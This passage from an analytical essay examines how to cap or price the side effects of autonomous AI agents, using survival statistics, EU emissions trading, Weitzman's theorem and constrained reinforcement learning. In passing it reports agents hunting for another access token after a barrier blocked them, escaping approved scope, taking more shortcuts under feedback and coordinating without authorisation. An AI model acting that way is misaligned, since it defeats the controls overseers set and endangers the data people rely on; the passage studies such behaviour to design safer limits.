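A running total doesn't suit a harm that is unacceptable even once, such as deleting the live database. For this kind of harm, a designer can decide what probability to tolerate and limit how many attempts the agent may make. That limit would restrict retries like the PocketOS agent's search for another token.

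Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, calculates such a limit with a standard method from survival statistics. In the model, a run ends when the agent completes the task as approved, when it stops safely and says the task is impossible or hands it to a person, when a monitor stops it, or when it causes an effect outside its approved scope, which Bouke calls an escape. Otherwise the agent tries again, including after a barrier blocks an out-of-scope action.

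Write e for the chance of an escape at each attempt, and h for the chance that the run ends at that attempt in any of these ways, including an escape. Both apply to a run that is still going. If they stay constant, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

If the designer tolerates a chance of ε, the largest acceptable number of attempts is

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

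If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of an escape and a 0.05 chance that the run ends, and the tolerance is 0.01, then εh/e is 0.5. Since ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 is 13.5, the agent gets 13 attempts. The total chance of an escape over those attempts is 0.97%, and a fourteenth would raise it to 1.02%.

If the run could end only in an escape, the limit would be 10 attempts. The limit can be three higher because many runs finish harmlessly before making that many attempts.

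The limit depends heavily on e. With h still at 0.05, doubling e to 0.002 cuts the limit from 13 attempts to 5. Halving e to 0.0005 removes the need for a limit, because only one run in a hundred would end in an escape, however long the runs lasted. Making the agent more likely to stop safely, so that h rises to 0.1, has the same effect with e at 0.001. Developers may therefore gain more from training agents to stop safely than from limiting their attempts.

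Few developers could fill in these numbers today. To be 95% confident that e is no higher than 0.001, a tester would have to observe about 3,000 attempts with no escapes. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that none reported everything needed to estimate the probabilities, and only 26 treated a safe stop as a separate outcome.

The assumption that e stays constant is also doubtful. Bouke cites research in which agents tried more shortcuts over successive rounds of feedback. In one developer's figures, unauthorised coordination between agents was about 47 times as common on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. An agent on its thirteenth attempt is more likely than average to have an impossible task, so its e is probably above average too, and 13 attempts may be too many. Bouke therefore describes the limit as conditional on the model, not as a guarantee.

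The limit also covers only one agent. If three subagents each get 13 attempts and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 2.9%. To keep that chance below 1%, each could have only three attempts. The total of nine is lower than the 13 allowed for a single agent because more of the attempts are early ones, which are the most likely to take place.

### Europe's plan for a slower decline

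Even a carefully calculated total comes under pressure once it starts to cause hardship, as the EU's emissions trading system shows. Each year the EU lowers its cap on allowances by a percentage of a fixed historical quantity, not of the previous year's cap, so the cap falls in a straight line towards zero. This percentage, called the linear reduction factor, is now 4.3% and rises to 4.4% in 2028. At that pace the EU would issue its last new allowances around 2039.

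On 17 July 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed lowering the factor to 3.7% for 2031–35 and 1.7% from 2036. The cap would then not reach nearly zero until 2048, according to calculations in *Out of balance*, a policy brief from Germany's Öko-Institut (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026).

The proposal also has a condition for tightening the cap again. The slow decline after 2036 relies partly on the EU buying credits for emission cuts abroad. According to *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) by ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets, the Commission would have to report on those credits by January 2033. If good credits were unavailable, the factor would be 2.7% from 2036.

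The European Commission's main argument is that the present pace goes beyond what the law requires. EU law sets a target of cutting net emissions to 90% below their 1990 level by 2040, and the Commission argues in *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) that a cap of zero by about that year would be unrealistic and unnecessary. It also wants to give industry more time to invest. Some governments had asked for much bigger changes. *Q&A*, Dwyer's (2026) overview for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, had called the system an "existential risk" to key industries, and that Italy had wanted to suspend it.

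Opponents object to both the extra emissions and the change of plan. The environmental group WWF estimates that the proposal would allow another 2 billion tonnes, and the Green politician Michael Bloss puts the figure at 1.4 billion. Before the proposal came out, dozens of investment organisations asked for a predictable system, because companies that invested early had expected allowances to become scarce. Graichen and colleagues want the factor to stay at 4.4% until at least 2035.

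Both sides can be right about the numbers, because the Commission is defending the level of emissions in 2040 and its critics are counting the total up to then and beyond. The proposed caps in Graichen and colleagues' brief fall from 826 million tonnes in 2030 to 471 million in 2035 and 302 million in 2040. Together they allow about 1.3 billion tonnes more by 2040 than the present pace would, and about 2.5 billion more by the time the cap runs out. Graichen and colleagues accept that these caps fit the 2040 target. But warming depends on total emissions, and a target for a single year does little to limit them. A company would make the same mistake if it required its agents to cut their wrong merges to one a day by December but ignored how many they made before then.

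The law is still under negotiation. Environment ministers discussed it on 12 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Environment Council* (2026). The European Parliament's Environment Committee adopted its own version on 7 December by 54 votes to 31, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). The three schedules compare as follows.

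| Years | Present pace continued | Commission | Environment Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031–33 | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 2034–35 | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2036–38 | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2039–40 | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

By the same rough arithmetic, the committee's schedule would remove about 0.3 billion of the extra 1.3 billion tonnes. The committee would also give industry considerably more free allowances than the Commission proposed, according to EUbusiness' *MEPs want compromise on EU plan for carbon market after 2030* (2026). The full Parliament is due to vote in December, and Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) suggests the committee's majority may not hold there. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a final text, which EU leaders hope to have by the end of March 2027.

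### When an agent's budget runs out

The EU is publicly debating the change more than four years before it would take effect, and the companies that emit can lobby but not vote. By contrast, an agent's budget is more likely to run out in the middle of a task, and the person who decides whether to increase it may be the one with the deadline.

Sahoo's military agents pause for re-authorisation once their budget is used up, and must present their planned actions and how much budget these would use. The commander then at least knows what an extension would be for. Restrictions start long before the budget runs out, because the share remaining is one of six measures of how well humans are in control. The lowest of the six is the overall score, and when it falls below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. A drone with a budget of 5 would reach this point after using just over 2. Asking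 early is sensible because some budget is left for an orderly stop, but it reduces the effective budget from 5 to about 2.

The budget in Sahoo's worked scenario also appears to grow without anyone recording it. At minute 33, 71% of the budget remains. At minute 45, the overall score is 0.86, which is possible only if at least 86% remains. Cumulative spending never goes down, so these figures are consistent only if someone enlarged or reset the budget in between, and the scenario mentions no such decision. This is probably a slip in an illustration, but a real ledger should prevent unrecorded increases by rejecting any that lack a name, an amount and a reason.

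The reason matters because a balance can change in two ways. If staff discover that splitting a wrong merge takes 45 minutes instead of 30, the company should correct its charges, much as Forster and colleagues revise the carbon budget when they get better data. If the company decides to accept more damage, it is changing the cap, as the Commission wants to do. Someone under pressure to finish will be tempted to present a higher cap as a correction by claiming that wrong merges do less damage than previously thought.

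Suppose the merging subagent has used 96 of its company's 100 hours and has two batches of 2,000 pairs left. Merging them and deleting the originals would use 25 hours per batch. Keeping the originals would use about one hour per batch, which still fits, so the first question is whether the agent can do the work using less of the budget. But if the contract for the old system ends on Friday and the originals must be deleted, the manager of the staff who do the repairs should have to approve the extra hours, because the project's leader gains from approving them and loses little if the merges go wrong.

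The company could raise the cap to 150 hours, or keep it at 100 and record a 50-hour exception with the approver's name, the reason and an end date. The agent may do the same things either way, but if the cap becomes 150, whoever plans the next job will probably start from 150. With an exception, the planner can see that the limit was 100 and that the company exceeded it once because a contract was ending. Neither choice adds staff time, and the company derived its cap from 160 spare hours, so whoever approves another 50 should also have to say what other work will wait.

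Exceptions that don't count toward a cap can become a second, unlimited budget. The European Commission's proposal would add 250 million allowances on top of the EU's cap and use the revenue to pay for removing CO2 from the air. Another 400 million would support early investment by industry, and companies also hold surplus allowances from earlier years. Graichen and colleagues estimate that if all these allowances gradually reached the market, emissions in 2040 could be twice that year's cap.

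The company should therefore count exceptions along with ordinary charges when it reports how much damage its agents have done. If it has approved an exception on each of the last three jobs, the 100-hour cap is probably wrong for this kind of work, and the company should recalculate it before granting a fourth exception.

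## A fixed limit compared with a price on each effect

An agent with a budget of 100 hours of repair work gains nothing by using 20 of them instead of 90. A designer who wants it to economise can instead put a price on every hour, so that the agent acts only when the action is worth more than the harm costs. The two forms are

limit form: choose the plan with the highest value among those with impact ≤ R

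price form: choose the plan with the highest (value − impact / R).

In the limit form, R is the total impact an agent may cause. In the price form, R is the impact it may cause for each point of value, so each unit of impact subtracts 1/R points. Raising R lets the agent cause more impact in both forms. The penalties in the SafeLife tests used the price form, as did Turner's 2018 formula, which worked as a limit only because the task score could never exceed 1.

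### Four plans for merging records

Suppose the merging subagent can choose among four plans, each with a value measured in points and an impact measured in hours of repair work. The last plan is a catastrophe because repairing its effects would take more hours than the staff have.

| Plan | Value | Impact | Limit form selects it from | Price form selects it above | Price form with a faulty objective |
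|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | R = 0 | R = 0 | R = 0 |
| Merge exact duplicates | 6 | 10 | R = 10 | R = 1.67 | R = 1.67 |
| Also merge likely duplicates | 9 | 25 | R = 25 | R = 5 | never |
| Merge anything similar and delete the originals | 10 | 200 | R = 200 | R = 175 | R = 2.02 |

Under the limit form, the subagent takes the most valuable plan that fits within the limit. Under the price form, it moves to a larger plan when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra value. Merging likely duplicates adds 15 hours and 3 points, so R must exceed 5. The catastrophe adds 175 hours and one more point, so R must exceed 175.

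The two Rs have different units, so 175 and 200 can't be compared directly, but the gaps between plans can. Once the subagent merges likely duplicates, the designer could multiply R by 35 in the price form before the subagent chose the catastrophe, but only by 8 in the limit form. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, prefers the price form partly for this reason. Each extra unit of value tends to require more impact than the last, and the price form counts this against the larger plans. Under the limit form, the subagent would use 175 hours to gain the last point as soon as the budget allowed it.

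This assumes that the subagent values the plans correctly. Suppose its objective rewards it for every record it removes, so it rates the catastrophe at 100 points instead of 10. The price form then selects the catastrophe from about R = 2.02 (190 extra hours divided by 94 extra points) and never selects the plan to merge likely duplicates. A limit of 25 hours still selects that plan, because it rules out the catastrophe however highly the subagent rates it.

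Both forms require an accurate measure of impact. If the company had measured the catastrophe at 20 hours instead of 200, a limit of 25 hours would have allowed it.

### Where the two forms match and where they don't

In simple cases, every limit has an equivalent price. To find it, the designer replaces the limit with a charge of λ for each unit of impact above it and a credit of λ for each unit below it:

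value − λ × (impact − limit).

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Because the limit is a constant, the plan that maximises this expression also maximises value − λ × impact, which is the price form with R = 1/λ. Lindner and colleagues describe the weight of an impact penalty as the multiplier on an implied limit. The correct λ is the shadow price, the value lost when the budget shrinks by one unit.

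*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) sets out when a price can replace a fixed limit. Roughly, plans have to vary continuously, extra impact has to bring diminishing value, and the designer has to know the right price, λ. The paper also gives an example in which no price works. The designer wants to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below 0.5, for an angle x between 0 and 90 degrees. The answer is 30 degrees. But minimising cos(x) + c × sin(x) gives 90 degrees for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees for any c above 1, which uses none of the allowance, while at c = 1 these two angles tie.

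For the same reason, the price form could no longer select the plan to merge likely duplicates. On a graph of value against impact, the price form can select only plans that would touch a string stretched tightly over the top of all the points. The faulty rating raised one end of the string so far that it no longer touched that plan.

A price can fail even when an agent may choose at random between actions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much as possible in a third place between them. It can do this by choosing at random between its two moves at every step, but no fixed set of rewards reliably produces this behaviour. Suppose the two regions earn the same reward. If that reward is lower than the reward for the middle,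 the agent spends half its time in the middle, which is too much. If it is higher, the agent enters one region and never leaves. If all three rewards are equal, every schedule earns the same total, including those that leave out a region.

Their solution is to keep changing the rewards while the agent works, raising the reward for a region the agent has neglected. Ramirez and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment during training, raising λ when a model breaks the limit and lowering it when the model is well within the limit. They tested this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed values of λ hit the target, and the closest one that met the requirement gave 74% accuracy. When they used the same 20 numbers to set how fast λ changed, 15 hit the target, with 84% accuracy.

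A designer can also turn a limit into a price that depends on the agent's balance. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method in which the penalty is zero while some budget remains and infinite once the agent exceeds it. This works only if the agent can see its balance. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that a large enough finite penalty for exceeding the limit keeps the agent within it on average. Only an infinite penalty rules out every run that would exceed the limit, which is what the company's ledger is supposed to do.

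Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a fixed limit makes it easier to hold a company accountable. Anyone can see that a company has raised its limit from 100 hours to 150. Lowering a penalty's weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty works better for a preference with no clear threshold. For example, the company might want shorter emails without being able to say how long is too long.

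### Raising R without suddenly selecting a catastrophe

Turner gives a condition under which a designer can safely raise R from a low starting value in the price form. It assumes that value runs from 0 to 1 and uses four numbers:

- C, the smallest impact of any catastrophe
- I, the largest impact of any reasonable plan, ignoring plans for which another plan offers more value without more impact
- u_high, the value of the best reasonable plan
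- u_low, the lowest value the designer would accept.

The agent will choose a reasonable plan by R = I / (u_high − u_low) at the latest, because from then on the best reasonable plan scores at least u_low even after paying for its impact. It can't choose a catastrophe before R = C, because the impact would cost more than 1 and the value is at most 1. The second figure divided by the first is

(C / I) × (u_high − u_low).

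If this ratio is at least 1 + α, Turner calls the plans α-buffered. Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and u_high and u_low are 0.3 apart. Then, after the agent first does something reasonable, R can triple before a catastrophe becomes the best plan. If u_low is 0.4, a sharper version of the argument gives a factor of 4.5, because the catastrophe has to beat a plan that is already fairly good.

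The designer should therefore multiply R by less than this factor at each step. With the faulty objective, if the designer instead lowers the penalty's weight in equal steps, from 1 to 0.7 and then 0.4, the subagent goes directly from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe. The starting value of R must also be safe, because the buffer is only a ratio. Turner again starts with the impact of one paperclip.

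A commenter on Turner's post preferred a limit, because an agent might find a plan with an enormous impact and an even larger value. Turner answered that value is bounded and that the condition rules such plans out. The bound alone doesn't help much, because a designer can rescale any finite set of values to fit between 0 and 1. Rescaling the faulty objective puts the catastrophe at 1 and the two reasonable plans at 0.06 and 0.09. The formula then gives 8 × 0.03 = 0.24, which provides no guarantee.

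So the condition requires that reasonable plans already earn a good share of the highest score available. The company could meet it by capping the score at 10 points, so that removing extra records never earns more than doing the job well. The formula would then give 8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

It is harder to establish that there is a gap in impact between reasonable plans and catastrophes. Turner admits that any estimate of the ratio between their impacts would be informal, but argues that it is at least the right thing to estimate. In the records job, the company would need to be confident that no plan the subagent might think of has an impact between 25 and 200 hours.

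### Weitzman's theorem

Economists have debated the same choice for decades. A government that wants less pollution can tax each tonne or cap the total, and if it knew everything, it could get the same result either way. Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which is better when the government must choose before it knows how much cutting pollution will cost firms.

Under a tax, firms pollute more if cutting turns out to be expensive and less if it turns out to be cheap. The government knows what the last tonne cut will cost, but not how much pollution there will be. Under a cap, it knows the total but not the cost. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

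Δ = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²).

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more tonne. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how quickly each further cut becomes more expensive. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further cut does less good than the one before. A price is better than a quantity limit if marginal cost has the steeper slope, and worse if marginal benefit does. The formula is an approximation for modest uncertainty, and it assumes that surprises in costs and benefits are independent. Uncertainty about benefits then drops out because it causes the same loss under both policies.

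An agent's cost of avoiding harm is the value of the work it gives up. Suppose the company expects that, once the agent has used 100 hours, one more hour would allow work worth €100 and do €100 of harm. The value of a further hour falls by €1 with each hour used. If the work turns out to be worth €20 more per hour than expected, an agent charged €100 an hour will use 120 hours, while one limited to 100 hours will stop there.

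If the harm of a further hour rises by €0.25 with each hour used, the best total is 116 hours. The price misses the best total by 4 hours and the limit misses it by 16, so the company loses €10 under the price and €160 under the limit. If the harm rises by €4 with each hour used, the best total is 104 hours, and the company loses €640 under the price and €40 under the limit.

Weitzman thought a price could be a disastrous choice far more often than a quantity could. When marginal cost is flat, for example, a small error in the price changes the quantity enormously. Agents often do repetitive work of this kind. If each batch of merges is worth €3,000 and uses 25 hours, an agent that pays €110 an hour will do every batch, and one that pays €130 will do none.

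The theorem also assumes that firms know their own costs. A price is useful because it lets them act on this knowledge, which the government lacks. An agent with a faulty objective would be acting on a mistake, so the theorem's case for a price is probably weaker for agents.

### Which case lasting harm resembles

One argument for putting a price on lasting harm comes from climate policy. One year of emissions adds little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so each tonne emitted that year does about the same damage, and the marginal benefit of cutting emissions is nearly flat. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) extended Weitzman's rule to harm that accumulates and estimated that, for greenhouse gases, a price would bring several times the net benefit of a quantity limit.

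Newell and Pizer's argument relies on a large existing stock, and they warn that it may fail if the stock is less than about twenty times the amount added each year. In the records company, old errors would take 30 hours to repair and the agents may add another 100 hours, so new harm could be most of the total. They also found that slow decay, low discounting and persistent cost surprises all favour a fixed limit. All three conditions apply here, since wrong merges don't decay, discounting hardly matters over ten days, and one bad matching rule can affect batch after batch. Harm is also likely to rise steeply once repairs need more time than the staff have.

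Even for carbon, later research has weakened the case for a price. Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *Stocks & Shocks*, showed that the usual argument works only if unexpected changes in cost are temporary. Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, explain how lasting changes can favour a cap. Suppose a new technology unexpectedly makes it cheaper to cut emissions, now and in future. Future emissions will be lower, so less carbon dioxide will accumulate and a tonne emitted today will do less harm than the government expected. Because cutting is cheaper, firms should cut somewhat more than planned, but a tax makes them cut too much. Under plausible assumptions a cap does better, even though the harm per tonne hardly depends on the total.

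The number of agents matters too. Weitzman found that having many firms with independent costs favours a price, because the firms that can cut cheaply will cut more. Copies of one model are likely to misjudge the same records in the same way, so fifty copies may behave more like one large firm.

A limit is therefore the safer choice for lasting harm when the total harm could approach the most that people can repair, or when the agent's judgement of value is in doubt. A price suits small harms that stay far below any threshold. For example, if a company has hundreds of support staff and its agents cause a few ten-minute corrections a day, the fiftieth correction burdens staff about as much as the first.

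### Floors, ceilings and reserves

Governments often combine a fixed limit with a price, an idea that economists have studied since the 1970s. In an emissions trading system, a price floor is usually a minimum price at auction. If cutting emissions is cheap, some allowances stay unsold and emissions fall below the cap. With a price ceiling, the government sells extra allowances at a set price, so emissions can rise above the cap if cutting them is very expensive. A cost containment reserve limits how many extra allowances the government can sell.

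*A Cap-and-Trade Commitment Policy with Allowance Banking* (Kuusela and Lintunen, 2019) reports that most major carbon markets now have such a reserve or a minimum auction price. It shows that letting companies save allowances also creates a price floor, since nobody sells an allowance today for less than its expected future value, after discounting. In its model, a cap with saving but no borrowing can beat both a tax and an ordinary cap when the two slopes in Weitzman's rule are similar. The EU's market stability reserve instead adjusts the supply of allowances according to how many are left over.

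*Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* (2010) recommends a price that rises with total emissions, because each further tonne does more damage. An agent's price could similarly rise as its balance falls. At 0.1 points per hour of repairs, the merging subagent would merge likely duplicates, because this earns 0.2 points for each extra hour. At 0.3 points, it would merge only exact duplicates.

The simplest combination is a price on every hour plus a limit on the total. With a price of 0.1 points and a limit of 30 hours, the subagent merges likely duplicates under both the correct and the faulty objective. If the company mistakenly sets the limit at 250 hours but the objective is correct, the price still makes the catastrophe a bad choice, because it scores 10 − 20 = −10. If the objective is faulty but the limit is 30 hours, the limit rules out the catastrophe. The subagent chooses the catastrophe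 only if the company makes both mistakes.

The ledger could enforce both the limit and the price from outside the agent. The agent would state each action's value, and the ledger would block the action if its charge at the current price exceeded that value or the remaining balance. The agent could pass the price check by exaggerating the value, but this wouldn't let it exceed the limit.

A price ceiling is harder to adapt to an agent, because a firm pays real money for extra allowances, whereas an agent gives up points from its own objective. If a catastrophe is worth 100 points to the agent and requires 200 extra hours of allowance, the agent still gains from causing it whenever the penalty is below half a point per hour.

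A reserve controlled by a person avoids this problem. The company could give its agents 80 of the 100 hours and let the manager of the repair staff release the other 20, five at a time, after seeing what work remains. The reserve is part of the cap, so the total is still 100 hours even if the manager releases all of it.

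## Spending the allowance during a single task

A company that lets its agents cause up to 100 hours of repair work has decided how much damage it will accept, but the agents still have to choose which actions to use the hours on. If they use 90 on the first day, they may have to stop with the job half done. If they use too few, they may leave thousands of duplicates that they could have merged at little risk.

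### Limits that hold only on average

Researchers usually model this kind of problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action, and the probability of each next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a limit d on the total cost. The designer then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that solves

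maximise E[Σ reward] subject to E[Σ γ^t × cost at step t] ≤ d.

E is the average over all the ways a run could turn out, and γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later costs count less. In the records job, the state is which records the agents have copied and merged so far, the reward is for finished work, the cost is hours of repair, and d is 100.

Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still cause more damage in one job than the company can repair. Suppose a policy causes no damage in nine jobs out of ten and 1,000 hours of repair work in the tenth. Its average is 100 hours, which meets the limit, but the company's staff have only 160 hours to spare.

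Ordinary training can produce policies like this. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum with no randomness in its motion. Two standard methods produced policies that met the limit on average, but stayed under it from some starting positions and went over it from others. In further tests with simulated robots, limiting the expected shortfall instead of the average still left a significant number of runs over the limit.

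### Showing the agent its balance

To keep every run within the limit, an agent has to know how much of its budget it has already used. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small example. An agent can go left, which earns a reward, does one unit of damage and returns it to where it was, or go right, which ends the run. If the budget is three units, the best plan is to go left three times and then right. But the agent is in the same state every time it chooses, so if its policy depends only on the state and gives any chance of going left, it might go left four times in a row. The only such policy that never exceeds the budget is to go right immediately, which earns the least. An agent that can also see its remaining budget can follow the best plan.

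The same problem can arise even when the limit is only an average. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot with two routes through a hazardous area that cross in the middle. Either route is within budget, but a robot that switches from one to the other where they cross can exceed the budget.

Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", adds the remaining budget z to the state. At the start, z equals d. Then, at every step:

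1. The agent sees the ordinary state and z, and chooses an action.
2. The simulation updates the balance: new z = (z − cost) / γ.
3. If z is at least zero, the agent is scored on its task as usual. If z is below zero, it gets an infinitely bad score.

Costs are never negative, so a balance that falls below zero stays there. Checking the balance at every step is therefore the same as checking the total at the end. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy under this scoring has a finite average score, the probability that it exceeds the budget is zero.

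Dividing by the discount factor γ adjusts for later charges counting less, so a γ below 1 is a poor choice for lasting harm. With a budget of 10 and γ at 0.9, a charge of 1 leaves (10 − 1) / 0.9 = 10, so the agent could do one unit of damage at every step forever. With γ at 1, the rule is plain subtraction, as in the company's ledger. Sootla and colleagues used 1 for Sauté RL in all their experiments.

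A computer can't train with an infinite penalty, so Sauté RL used a large finite one, such as 200 when ordinary scores ran from 0 to 1 per step. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the limit, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased that number again, probably for numerical reasons. In a simpler pendulum task, Sauté RL added the remaining budget to three standard training methods, and every test run stayed within the limit. The comparison methods, which only had to meet the limit on average, had some runs over it. In a harder task with a simulated robot and dozens of measurements in its state, a few Sauté runs also exceeded the limit.

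Because the budget is the starting value of z, one policy can work with different budgets. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with 40 or 80 as agents trained for those amounts, apart from a few overruns. Agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 complied better. A policy that can handle different budgets would suit the records company, where a manager may release extra hours halfway through a job. But Sauté RL doesn't prevent overruns during training, and Sootla and colleagues didn't test it with several budgets at once.

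### Keeping enough to stop safely

A positive balance can still be too small. If the copying subagent stops halfway, tidying up the half-copied records uses hours as well. Castellano and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest balance an agent needs before it takes action a in state s:

k(s, a) = max over every possible next state s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

The formula assumes that the next state is the worst possible one and that the agent then continues as carefully as it can. The agent may take the action only if its balance is at least k. In the paper, each step does either no damage or one unit, but the same calculation works when damage is measured in hours.

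Say the merging subagent has 10 hours left in its allowance and is considering another batch. If the batch goes well, it uses 1 hour, and handing over to a person afterwards could use 3 more. If it goes badly, it uses 5 hours, and the handover could use 6 more. The worst case is 11 hours, so the subagent should refuse the batch, even though the batch alone would use at most 5.

This rule ignores probability. A one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a likely one, and almost any action on a real company's systems could conceivably exceed the budget, so an agent that followed the rule strictly would do very little. The company could use 95% quantiles instead of worst cases, as Mohammadi's ledger does, but then the limit would no longer be certain to hold.

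### Budgets that rise with bad luck

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) make a similar check using average costs. They first use recorded data to estimate the lowest average cost an agent could still achieve after each action. Then they train the agent, without real-world experiments, to earn as much reward as possible using only actions whose lowest future cost fits within its balance.

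When nothing is random, plain subtraction is enough to keep such an agent within its limit. Chance complicates this. Suppose the agent has 10 units, and an action costs nothing now but is equally likely to lead to a state where it will need at least 4 units or one where it will need at least 12. The average is 8, so the action passes the check. In the bad case, however, the agent has 10 units and needs 12, and no action is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the balance differently:

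new balance = lowest future cost from the new state + (old balance − lowest future cost of the action) / γ.

With γ at 1, the agent had 2 units more than it needed, and it keeps that margin. Its new balance is 6 after good luck and 14 after bad luck, which still averages 10. This method guarantees the limit only on average. The company couldn't run its ledger this way, because it would have to issue 4 extra hours whenever a job went badly.

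Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 simulated tasks, mostly involving robots and driving, against four other methods that adapt to different budgets. Only their method kept its average cost within the limit on every task, and it beat all the others on 16. Individual runs could still go far over the limit. On one task the average cost was 0.79 of the limit, but the reported spread was 2.10, so some results must have been several times the limit.

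They also trained an agent to steer ships through the Singapore Strait, using about two years of recorded voyages. Each time the ship came within 555 metres of another vessel, the agent incurred a cost of 1. In the busiest traffic, the rate of these close encounters was 30% for the human captains and 26% for the agent, which reached its destination in 88% of runs. The next most successful method had a lower rate of close encounters, 23%, but reached its destination in only 73% of runs. The other ships replayed their recorded routes, so the test doesn't show how real crews would react to the agent.

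### Tasks that never end

Some agents have no final step, such as one that keeps a customer database tidy for years. A fixed total would eventually stop it, so a designer might limit the average cost per step instead. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* adds a running account of the excess to the state. If x is the amount by which the agent is over its limit so far, the total penalty is

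0 if x ≤ 0, Λx² / (2W) if x is between 0 and W, and Λ(x − W/2) above that,

where Λ and W are constants. At each step, the agent pays the increase in this penalty or gets back the decrease. A small excess costs little, each further unit costs more, and beyond W the price per unit stays at Λ.

After T steps, both the excess and the reward lost while learning are, with high probability, at most on the order of √T. If the agent runs 100 times as long, the bound on its total excess grows about tenfold, and the bound on its average excess per step falls to about a tenth. In a 32,000-step test on a small artificial problem, the excess grew more slowly than the number of steps, while under two earlier methods it grew in proportion to the number of steps.

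The guarantee applies to problems with a finite number of states in which the impact of every action is known in advance. Because it limits a rate, it is better suited to effects that fade than to lasting ones, such as wrong merges.

### Spending now or waiting

Suppose the merging subagent has 10 units left and can do a job today that is worth 5 points. There is a 50% chance that a job worth 12 points will come up tomorrow, and either job would use all 10 units. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6 points on average, so the subagent should wait. If the chance is only 40%, waiting is worth 4.8 points, and the subagent should do today's job. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is 5/12, or about 42%.

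In general, write V(b) for the value the agent can expect to earn after today with b units. It should act today if

value today ≥ V(b) − V(b − charge).

The right-hand side is the value that the agent gives up later by using the units now. In the example, this is 6 points at even odds, or 0.6 per unit, and 0.48 per unit at a 40% chance. These per-unit figures are the shadow price of tomorrow's budget, averaged over the ten units. Today's job earns 0.5 per unit, which lies between them. The shadow price of a single unit is more erratic because neither job can be split. At even odds, an agent that starts tomorrow with 9 units instead of 10 loses the whole 6 points, but an eleventh unit would add nothing. The shadow price changes more smoothly when an agent does many small jobs.

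The shadow price depends on how many opportunities remain. If the 12-point job has a 50% chance of coming up on each of the next three days, the agent has a 7/8 chance of getting to do it, and its 10 units are worth 10.5 points. They are worth 9 points with two days left, 6 with one, and nothing after that. The shadow price also falls if the balance is larger. With 20 units, the agent can do today's job and still do tomorrow's, so it should always do today's.

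### Units that are about to expire

On the last day of a job, V is zero whatever the balance. Under the formula, the agent should then use its remaining units on anything of even slight value, unless the company lets it keep them for the next job.

Using up the whole allowance can be sensible when it covers computing resources. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) presents a search method for language-model agents. After finding an answer, the method usually keeps looking for alternatives until it has used up its budget of tokens or tool calls. If the budget is nearly gone and the agent still has no answer, the software forces it to give one based on what it has found so far.

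Neither rule suits side effects. Staff can spend any unused repair hours on other work, and a forced last-minute action may do more damage than no action. The company can correct for this by keeping the limit and also subtracting 0.1 points for each repair hour used. A job that is worth half a point and uses 10 hours then scores −0.5, so the agent skips it even on the last day. The penalty also changes the earlier choice when the chance of a 12-point job is 40%. Today's job is now worth 5 − 1 = 4 points and waiting is worth 0.4 × (12 − 1) = 4.4, so the agent should wait. With the limit alone, unused hours counted for nothing, which made waiting look worse than it was.

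An agent can also become too cautious. When Sootla and colleagues hid the balance from the double-pendulum agent but kept the penalty for exceeding the budget, the agent used much less than it was allowed and did considerably worse at its task. It had to behave as if it might be near the limit at any moment. In a few runs of the harder robot task, even agents that could see their balance seemed to put safety ahead of the task.

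### How well language-model agents judge a budget

Experiments on whether language-model agents respect budgets have set limits on resources such as tokens, steps or tool calls. None tested whether agents could keep unintended damage below a stated total. The results are still useful, because an agent that misjudges how many tokens it will need may well misjudge how many repair hours it will need.

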